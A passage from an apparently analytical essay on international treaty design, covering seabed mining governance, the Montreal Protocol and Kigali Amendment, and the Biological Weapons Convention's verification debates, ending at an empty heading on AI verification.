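Countries without Antarctic research programmes had no part in these decisions. In 1983 Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations against what it saw as a rich countries' club, arguing that Antarctica should belong to everyone. The treaty members gave votes to India and Brazil that year and to China in 1985, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. Malaysia had taken its argument from the negotiations over the deep seabed.

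In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the ocean floor beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. The phrase means that no state may own the area or its minerals, that an international body manages them for everyone, and that all countries share the proceeds. The main attraction was polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The richest known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

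The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, turned the principle into law. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to issue contracts and collect payments. Under the convention, a company from an industrial state applies for an area big enough for two mines and splits it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company doesn't know which half it will get, so it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

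President Reagan refused to sign the convention. American companies were among the leaders in developing seabed mining, and Reagan objected that the text would force them to hand over technology and let other countries change the terms without American consent. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially, but governments could already see who was likely to do it first, so they were no longer very uncertain about which countries the rules would help or hurt.

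Congress had already passed its own mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, as a stopgap until the United States joined a treaty. The act allowed American companies to explore and mine in international waters, an approach that resembled freedom of the seas. It also imposed a tax on nodules that was meant to fund payments to other countries, which resembled common heritage. According to *THE ORE WITHOUT A COMMON COURT* (Perera, 2026), a commentary on the act, the tax ended in June 1990, but the right to apply for a permit continued.

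### What the industrial states won in 1994

Six other industrial countries, including Britain, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, had passed similar national laws by 1985. The convention was therefore about to take effect without most of the states that were able to mine the seabed. Metal prices had also been lower than the miners had hoped, which made the terms easier to change. An agreement in July 1994 rewrote most of the terms that the industrial states disliked.

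| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies could be made to sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise seeks it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Output | Limits to protect countries that mine on land | No such limits |
| The first Enterprise mine | Members help to finance it | Members have no duty to finance it |
| Voting | No seat reserved for the United States | A council seat for the largest economy, and blocking power for groups of members |
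| Later changes | Three quarters of members could change the mining system for all | That power removed |

Almost all the industrial states then joined. Britain, Germany, Japan and Russia now sponsor seabed exploration through the Authority, although each once had a law that would have let it act independently of it. They gave up little profit at the time, but have mostly kept to the Authority's system as interest in the minerals has grown.

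President Clinton sent the convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate, which has never voted on them. By 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to block approval. Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* attributes the United States' absence from the convention partly to continuing concern about Part XI. The concessions in the 1994 agreement had met most of Reagan's specific complaints but could not satisfy senators who objected to any international body having authority over American miners.

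American companies still saw value in the Authority's contracts. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* records that Lockheed Martin has held two American exploration licences since 1984. In the 2010s the company also obtained contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary. An American licence gives weaker protection. It keeps out other American companies but can't by itself keep out a Chinese one, because the 1980 act disclaims any American sovereignty or exclusive right over the seabed.

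### Washington reopens its own route

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits for the international seabed. The order, *Executive Order 14285* (2025), cites national security, supplies of metals that foreign adversaries do not control, and China's growing influence over seabed minerals. It also calls for a study of whether the United States could share benefits from such mining with other countries.

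The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary within days. Two of its other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). The contracts cover areas the Authority had reserved for developing countries.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles American applications, changed its rules on 21 January 2026. A company previously had to obtain an exploration licence before applying for a permit to mine, but it can now apply for both at once. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) explains that exploration technology and knowledge of the sea floor have improved greatly since the 1980s. Opponents sent nearly 99% of the 24,441 comments the agency received, but most of those were copies from organised campaigns.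 About 85% of the 1,736 individual submissions were opposed.

TMC filed under the new rule the next day and expanded the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lithuania. The area contains an estimated 619 million tonnes of nodules, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026). At the company's planned output of 12 million tonnes a year, the nodules would last about 50 years.

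As of early December 2026, NOAA has not granted the permit. It says it will decide by mid-December whether to certify the application. Some news reports have confused certification with the permit. Certification would mean TMC has the money and technical ability to mine and that its plan meets the law's requirements. NOAA would then have to publish an environmental study, take comments on it and make a final decision. In The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), its chief executive, Gerard Barron, says he expects the permit within a year. In May the company had expected it by the end of March 2027.

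The first lawsuit over these applications concerns another 122,000 square kilometres, which TMC applied to explore but not mine. NOAA certified that application in May. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had illegally withheld studies and company information that the public needed to judge the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A win would not directly stop the mining application, but it could force NOAA to disclose more in later cases.

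Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so it is still unclear how much anyone will earn. On 19 November the US government auctioned exploration leases off American Samoa, in American waters where it doesn't need the Authority's consent. Only two companies attended, and one bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres, or 19 cents an acre, as Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reported. The low price partly reflects how little anyone knows about those areas, but it doesn't suggest strong demand.

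### Can a country mine what it has not agreed to share?

The American government never accepted Part XI and does not consider itself bound by it. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and says it can license its own citizens to mine (Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) summarises the claim). Supporters of this position add that the Authority has spent more than a decade on mining rules without finishing them, and that a country short of critical metals should not have to wait for 172 members to agree.

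Other governments and many lawyers reply that nearly every state has accepted the Authority's control, and that it has become customary law, which binds even states that did not sign. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says American permits arguably break that law. But a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can usually escape it, and the United States has objected to this one since the 1980s.

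The case for environmental duties is stronger. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the convention's rules on pollution from its rules on who gets the minerals, and argues that customary law already requires the United States to prevent harm and assess environmental effects before mining, even if it owes the Authority no royalties. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that can drift beyond a licensed area, so the harm can spread beyond the country that agreed to it. But the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the convention's courts, so other states cannot easily bring it before them.

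Convention members have more power over TMC's partners. The company plans to use a ship owned by Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, and may process its first nodules in Japan. Both countries belong to the convention, which bars members from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its system. Either government could make TMC's business much harder without confronting the United States directly, if it were willing to accept the diplomatic consequences.

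### An unfinished code and a cautious inquiry

In 2000 the Authority adopted rules for nodule exploration, and it has issued 31 exploration contracts for various minerals, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It still has no mining code, the rules under which a company could extract minerals for sale. In 2021 Nauru (renamed Naoero in July 2026) invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish the code or consider applications without it. The deadline passed in July 2023.

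In March 2026 the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to finish the code by the end of the year, partly in response to Trump. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements (Grist, *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*). They include how to share the proceeds and who pays for damage (A&O Shearman, *Deep Sea Mining In 2026*, 2026). The annual session ended in July without a code, and more than 45 countries now support a moratorium (blue News, *Deep-sea mining*, 2026). Some of the delay is deliberate, because those countries want mining to wait until scientists understand the damage.

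The Authority has responded to TMC mainly by opening an inquiry. After the company turned to the US government, the Authority's governing council asked its legal and technical experts whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. Perera says the council's questions covered whether NORI and TOML had passed information from their contracts to TMC's American subsidiary, and that no public evidence yet establishes a breach.

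The two subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, complaining that nobody had told them the basis of the allegations. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the subsidiaries the information they needed to respond. The chamber refused to suspend the inquiry and did not decide whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). Two days later the council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

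This is very different from grim trigger. TMC is seeking American permission to mine an area that partly overlaps the one its subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority. Those contracts stop companies from other member states from claiming the same nodules, which American law can't do. TMC could therefore benefit from the Authority's protection while mining outside its rules, unless the inquiry leads to the loss of the contracts. But if the Authority cancelled them without proof, other contractors would have reason to doubt their own rights.

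### Who was outside, and what they were asked to give up

The Antarctic Treaty began with twelve countries and gave new members a vote only if they did substantial research in Antarctica. This was unfair to poor countries, but every state with a serious presence on the continent belonged to the treaty. The seabed convention was much fairer in giving every country a voice, but the United States, home to some of the leading mining companies, stayed out. The later history of Antarctica suggests that it is easier to admit weaker states once a rule is working than to recruit the strongest state after it has refused.

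The two regimes also required different concessions from the United States. In Antarctica it gave up military bases, the chance to make a new claim and, from 1998, mining that nobody could yet do profitably. In return, its scientists could work anywhere on the continent, including land that seven other countries claimed, and the Soviet military was kept out. On the seabed, the 1982 text would have required the United States to share technology and revenue from an industry it expected to lead, mainly in return for legal security. By the time the 1994 agreement improved these terms, opposition in the Senate had become partly a matter of principle.

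Timing helped Antarctica as well. Its members completed a ban before any company had a mine to defend, and they didn't have to agree on royalties, liability or acceptable damage. The seabed negotiators settled the principle in 1982 but left those details for later, when companies had spent money and sponsoring countries expected an income. Wilson doubts that finishing the code now would bring the unilateral miners back. Finishing it by 2023 might have kept TMC in the Authority's system, where the company had worked for over a decade, turning to American law only when progress stalled. But if the code had set strict environmental limits or high royalties, TMC could still have used the 1980 act to avoid them.

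## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Unlike the seabed convention, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had strong American backing, although the United States was a leading producer of the chemicals it restricts. The protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

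Without controls, ozone loss could have become a catastrophe. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

### A warning from Antarctica

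The main cause of ozone depletion was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, stable and not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom survives each reaction with ozone, so it can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules. The most common CFCs last for 50 to 100 years, so much of the benefit of stopping production would go to people not yet born.

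The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. They acted on a disputed theory and the alarming observation of the hole, before anyone could identify victims. This is a partial exception to the view, common among the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed, that governments need a disaster before they act.

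### How Reagan's government came to want a treaty

American CFC producers fought regulation for a decade. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users supported international limits, and DuPont soon did the same. A lawsuit by an environmental group had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a deadline for deciding on new rules, and the companies feared limits that would bind them but not their European competitors. CFCs also earned thin profits, and patented substitutes might earn more. DuPont thought it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. These incentives led DuPont to support limits, but it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, when the scientific evidence was much stronger.

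Some members of Reagan's cabinet still objected. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the press ridiculed the idea. The State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts, and the president's economic advisers found that the benefits of cuts far exceeded the costs. Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed, sided with the State Department and the EPA in June 1987. The Senate approved the treaty the next year by 83 to 0.

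The European Community produced more CFCs than the United States and exported many of them. Britain, France and Italy wanted to cap production capacity, which would have let companies with idle plants make more. Their chemical companies suspected that American rivals already had substitutes. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands favoured cuts, and members of the US Congress were threatening to restrict imports from countries without controls. The Community eventually agreed to freeze consumption in 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998.

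Margaret Thatcher's government resisted deep cuts to CFCs in 1987, but Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, later became one of the treaty's main supporters. Britain hosted a conference in 1989 to recruit more countries, and the parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs.

### What the United States could gain alone

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) explains American support for the protocol by comparing costs and benefits. The EPA's 1988 estimates, as reported by the economist Scott Barrett, extend more than a century ahead and are in 1985 dollars.

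| Who makes the cuts | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| All parties to the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

The United States was in a similar position to the country that bore 25% of the loss in the first example, but its benefits were far larger relative to its costs. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of 65, that benefit would still have covered the cost. Persuading other countries to join would add about $2,200 billion in American benefits at no extra cost in these estimates, so the government had a strong reason to pursue their participation through diplomacy.

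Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them among people not yet born. A government that looked only four years ahead would have counted almost none of this benefit. But acting cost so little that it did not require much patience, and producers could expect to profit from substitutes long before the ozone layer recovered.

Sunstein argues that the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol because its expected costs and benefits looked much worse than those of the Montreal Protocol. Daniel Magraw objects that this comparison understates the differences between ozone loss and climate change, and that governments may act for reasons other than relative costs and benefits. Both may be right about 1987. The figures help to explain why Reagan found the Montreal Protocol acceptable, but they leave out the lawsuit and public alarm that brought it to him for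 a decision.

### Why the trade ban gets stronger as more countries join

American self-interest does not explain why nearly 200 other parties joined. The treaty bars parties from trading CFCs with non-parties and from importing certain products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Non-parties that already obey the treaty's limits are exempt. The bans took effect in stages from 1990.

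Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Switching to substitutes costs each country $100 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts, and each benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it joins the treaty. Each country also earns $5 million a year from trade in the affected goods with each of the other 99. The treaty ends this trade between members and outsiders, so a country loses $5 million a year for every country that makes the opposite choice.

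| Other countries in the treaty | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 million | $495 million |
| 60 | $300 million | $295 million |
| 90 | $450 million | $145 million |

With a trade penalty, a country benefits from joining the treaty only once at least 60 others have joined. From then on, each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, which has no trade penalty, staying out becomes more attractive as membership grows.

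A treaty like this needs enough members before outsiders have a strong reason to join. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The United States, the European Community and Japan made up most of that consumption, so by the time the ban on trade with non-members applied, any exporter outside the treaty stood to lose its main markets. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and other affected goods, stayed out at first but joined in 1992. The trade rules seem to have been a main reason.

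The threat of a trade ban also has to be believable. Members lose some trade when they enforce the ban, but they gain if it stops CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that outsiders lost markets where they might otherwise have had a competitive advantage. The ban therefore benefited companies in member countries, which made it easier for their governments to support.

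### Paying poorer countries to join

China and India declined to join in 1987. They argued, reasonably, that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and were now asking poor countries to pay more for refrigerators. A trade ban alone might not have persuaded them to join, because both had large home markets.

The original treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person ten extra years to meet each limit. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. They set its first budget at $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

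Economists call such transfers side payments. In the example above, a fund that covered the whole $100 million cost would lower the tipping point from 60 other members to 50. A recipient that cheats also risks losing the payments. However, donors have to keep raising the money, and opponents in donor countries can portray the fund as foreign aid run by an international body.

### Tightening limits without a new treaty

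Halving CFC use would not have stopped the damage, so the first limits mattered less than the procedure for changing them. Parties can adopt an adjustment, a decision that tightens the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can adopt it. The new schedule binds every party after six months, without fresh ratification. A rule for a new family of chemicals needs an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

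In 1990 the parties used adjustments to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The OECD counts this procedure among the protocol's main innovations in international law, along with its fund, its use of scientific advice and its handling of violations. The prospect of further cuts probably also encouraged companies to invest in substitutes, which made those cuts cheaper.

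Adjustments conflict with the sovereigntist principle that voters should be able to reject a rule before it binds them. A country could in theory have to obey a schedule that its negotiators voted against. Defenders can reply that each legislature accepted the procedure when it ratified the treaty, that the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, and that any party may leave on one year's notice once it has been bound for four years. The threat of a vote may still make consensus easier to reach.

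A separate committee deals with countries that miss their targets, usually by agreeing on a plan and arranging help. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors later helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia had struggled to comply because its economy had collapsed, so aid and export restrictions might work less well on a government that could comply but preferred not to.

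### Did the treaty change what countries did?

Early statistical work on CFCs suggested that the protocol only formalised what countries would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* finds instead that the treaty made a real difference. It uses countries' behaviour when each managed CFCs alone to estimate how emissions would have developed without the treaty, then compares that path with the one the protocol required. The finding is far from certain, because it extends past behaviour into years when new science might have changed policy anyway.

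Timing helps reconcile the two views. The United States had good reason to make the first cuts alone, and several countries had begun theirs before the protocol took effect. The complete phase-out and the entry of China and India are much harder to explain without the treaty.

Lieberman, in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, argues that sceptics were right to doubt the threat and that the treaty cost more than necessary. Ultraviolet levels rose only modestly in most populated places, but governments were already cutting CFCs before the ozone losses grew large, so we cannot infer from that record how dangerous uncontrolled production would have been. The complaint about cost is more plausible, since tight deadlines created a black market in CFCs and left some owners with equipment that was expensive to service.

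### The missing CFC-11

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which foam makers had used heavily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

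Stations in South Korea and Japan are downwind of eastern China. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined readings from these stations with weather models and traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern mainland China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper.

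China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam companies, closed illegal plants and strengthened its monitoring. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The treaty's scientific advisers concluded that the episode was unlikely to delay the ozone layer's recovery significantly, according to Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed*. No country cut off trade with China, and the treaty survived. A mild response was enough because the cheating seems to have come from small companies defying Chinese law. The case is weaker evidence of how the parties would handle a large state that cheated deliberately.

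Detection took about six years, which is slow in Fearon's terms, and depended partly on luck. No station was well placed to trace the rest of the increase. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties discussed new stations again in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026 but could not agree on how to run them. A gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, also remains unexplained. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery.

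### Kigali and the American rollback

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase HFCs down. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the final cuts as 85% by 2036 for developed countries, 80% by 2045 for most developing ones, and 85% by 2047 for the rest. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it.

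The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American companies made many of the chemicals that replace HFCs, and from 2033 countries that had not ratified the amendment would be unable to trade HFCs with those that had. Congress had already ordered the same cuts at home in the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020. The Caesar Rodney Institute's *Economic Impact of Kigali Amendment* opposed ratification, estimating that it would cost American consumers up to $8 billion a year at its peak and objecting that it would send money abroad through the UN. Senators also voted to declare that China should not count as a developing country, a view that many supporters of the amendment shared.

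Trump's second administration has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement but kept it in the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment. In May 2026, however, the EPA loosened rules on where companies may use HFCs. For new supermarket refrigeration systems, it raised the limit on global warming potential, a measure of heat trapped relative to carbon dioxide, from 150 or 300 to 1,400 until 2032 (National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026)). The agency expects the changes to save businesses, mostly supermarkets, $976 million (Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026)).

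The AIM Act still requires total HFC supply to fall, so a rule that keeps demand up will raise prices. Three trade associations, including HARDI (2026), which represents equipment distributors, sued in June to restore the old deadlines for commercial refrigeration. They cite the EPA's own forecast that the delays will raise refrigerant prices by 12–24% by 2029. *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026) reports that several states and an environmental group have also sued.

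Companies that had prepared for the new refrigerants now have a stake in keeping the deadlines, which is some evidence that an early rule can change what powerful groups want. Their support is selective, though. The industry associations that back the deadlines also welcomed the EPA's decision to relax a rule on home air conditioners that would have left companies with unsold stock.

The protocol's funding is a weaker point. An expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the secretariat calls it adequate. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained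 Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### When will the ozone layer recover?

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

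The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, after an unusually small one in 2025. American government scientists attribute its size to the weather and still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Newman estimates that with the chlorine levels of 2000, the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

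Since 1987, the protocol has exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) contradicts both assumptions. Such use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If emissions continue at current rates, they could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Because the treaty already covers these chemicals, governments can negotiate limits under it, if they are willing to impose costs on a growing industry.

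### How far other treaties could copy it

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than most because few companies made CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the largest producer's home country stood to gain greatly even if it acted alone. On this view, the protocol succeeded because its members asked little of each other that was hard to do.

Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design, arguing that the Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join and comply that the Kyoto Protocol lacked. Kyoto set targets for several gases together but had no penalty for staying out comparable to Montreal's. Soon after Kyoto was adopted, Barrett (1998) warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that it might not deliver the cuts it promised. Barrett doubts that adding strong trade restrictions to a treaty like Kyoto would work, because they might lack credibility and legitimacy. Nearly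 all traded goods involve some carbon emissions, so a complete ban on trading them would badly hurt the treaty's own members. Barrett instead recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with enforcement suited to it.

HFCs offer a rough test of that advice, because Kyoto covered them from 1997. A rich country could meet its Kyoto target by cutting other gases, and developing countries had no targets at all. By 2016 world HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. Under the Kigali Amendment, consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Moving HFCs to a treaty with its own schedules, fund and future trade ban probably helped. But substitutes had also improved, and some governments had passed their own limits before Kigali took effect.

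Barrett's argument seems right about how the protocol grew from a deal among rich countries into a universal treaty, but the favourable economics better explains why the United States wanted it. That combination will be hard to reproduce for many catastrophic risks. A trade ban works when outsiders need a product that customs officers can recognise and members can afford to stop trading. It gives much less leverage over a government that neglects disease surveillance or runs an unsafe laboratory, because the danger does not come from a traded product.

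## A ban without inspections and a limit that expired: the Biological Weapons Convention and New START

Customs officers can do little to stop biological weapons, because a laboratory can make them with much the same equipment it uses for medicines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them permanently but has no inspections. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, included detailed inspections but could last no longer than 15 years. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on a huge scale, while Russia and the United States mostly kept to New START's limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

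### A weapon Nixon was willing to give up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Advisers had told him that the weapons were unreliable because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons were cheap enough for much weaker countries to copy, so it stood to gain if every country gave up biological weapons. *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, an American statement published by Scoop, stresses that Nixon acted before governments had negotiated the treaty.

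Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country now belongs to it.

Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban covers any microbe or toxin unless a member holds it for a peaceful or protective purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that having no fixed list of microbes keeps the ban up to date, since it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But anyone who finds a suspicious laboratory has to work out what it is for, which is the difficulty the American consultants of 1946 saw in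 inspecting national atomic plants.

The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. American officials pressed for inspections less than usual because they had already decided to give up their own biological weapons, thought the weapons had little military value and doubted that inspectors could find a small programme. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

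### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined the convention. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines and worked alongside the army's laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

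Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

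Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. This is one man's account, but if his colleagues thought the same, the lack of inspections both hid the Soviet programme and left the United States with no way to prove that it had kept its promise.

### The inspections Washington refused in 2001

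The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many members that the convention needed a system of checks, and in 1995 they began negotiating one. The draft protocol would have made governments declare their most relevant laboratories. An international organisation could then have visited some of them routinely and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. It argued that visits would create false confidence, because a determined violator could hide a weapons programme in an undeclared site or behind legitimate work. It also argued that visits would expose the trade secrets of American drug companies and details of US defences against biological attack. Supporters accepted that the protocol would miss some violations, but thought a moderate chance of discovery was better than none.

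The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them. Guthrie recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) that several delegations wanted to continue anyway. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but other countries could at least have tested whether the visits worked.

### Five days left in Geneva

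Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's mandate includes "possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025.

Delegations had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of their draft report when the BWC Working Group's ninth session closed in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because the hardest questions remain open and no delegation has to honour any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over exports. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and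 technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons.

The United States has also questioned wording about legally binding verification. In February it proposed that any checks cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations want the checks to cover more of the treaty, and some would include the commitment to share peaceful technology.

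Changes of government have complicated the talks. In 2022 the United States supported biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, but in 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed only those guidelines. Guthrie attributes the reversal to political change in the United States.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Even if it succeeds, the main result on verification will be another working group, which a review conference would set up in 2027. In an earlier report, CBW Events expected substantive negotiations only after the following conference, due in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

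### Trump's offer of AI verification

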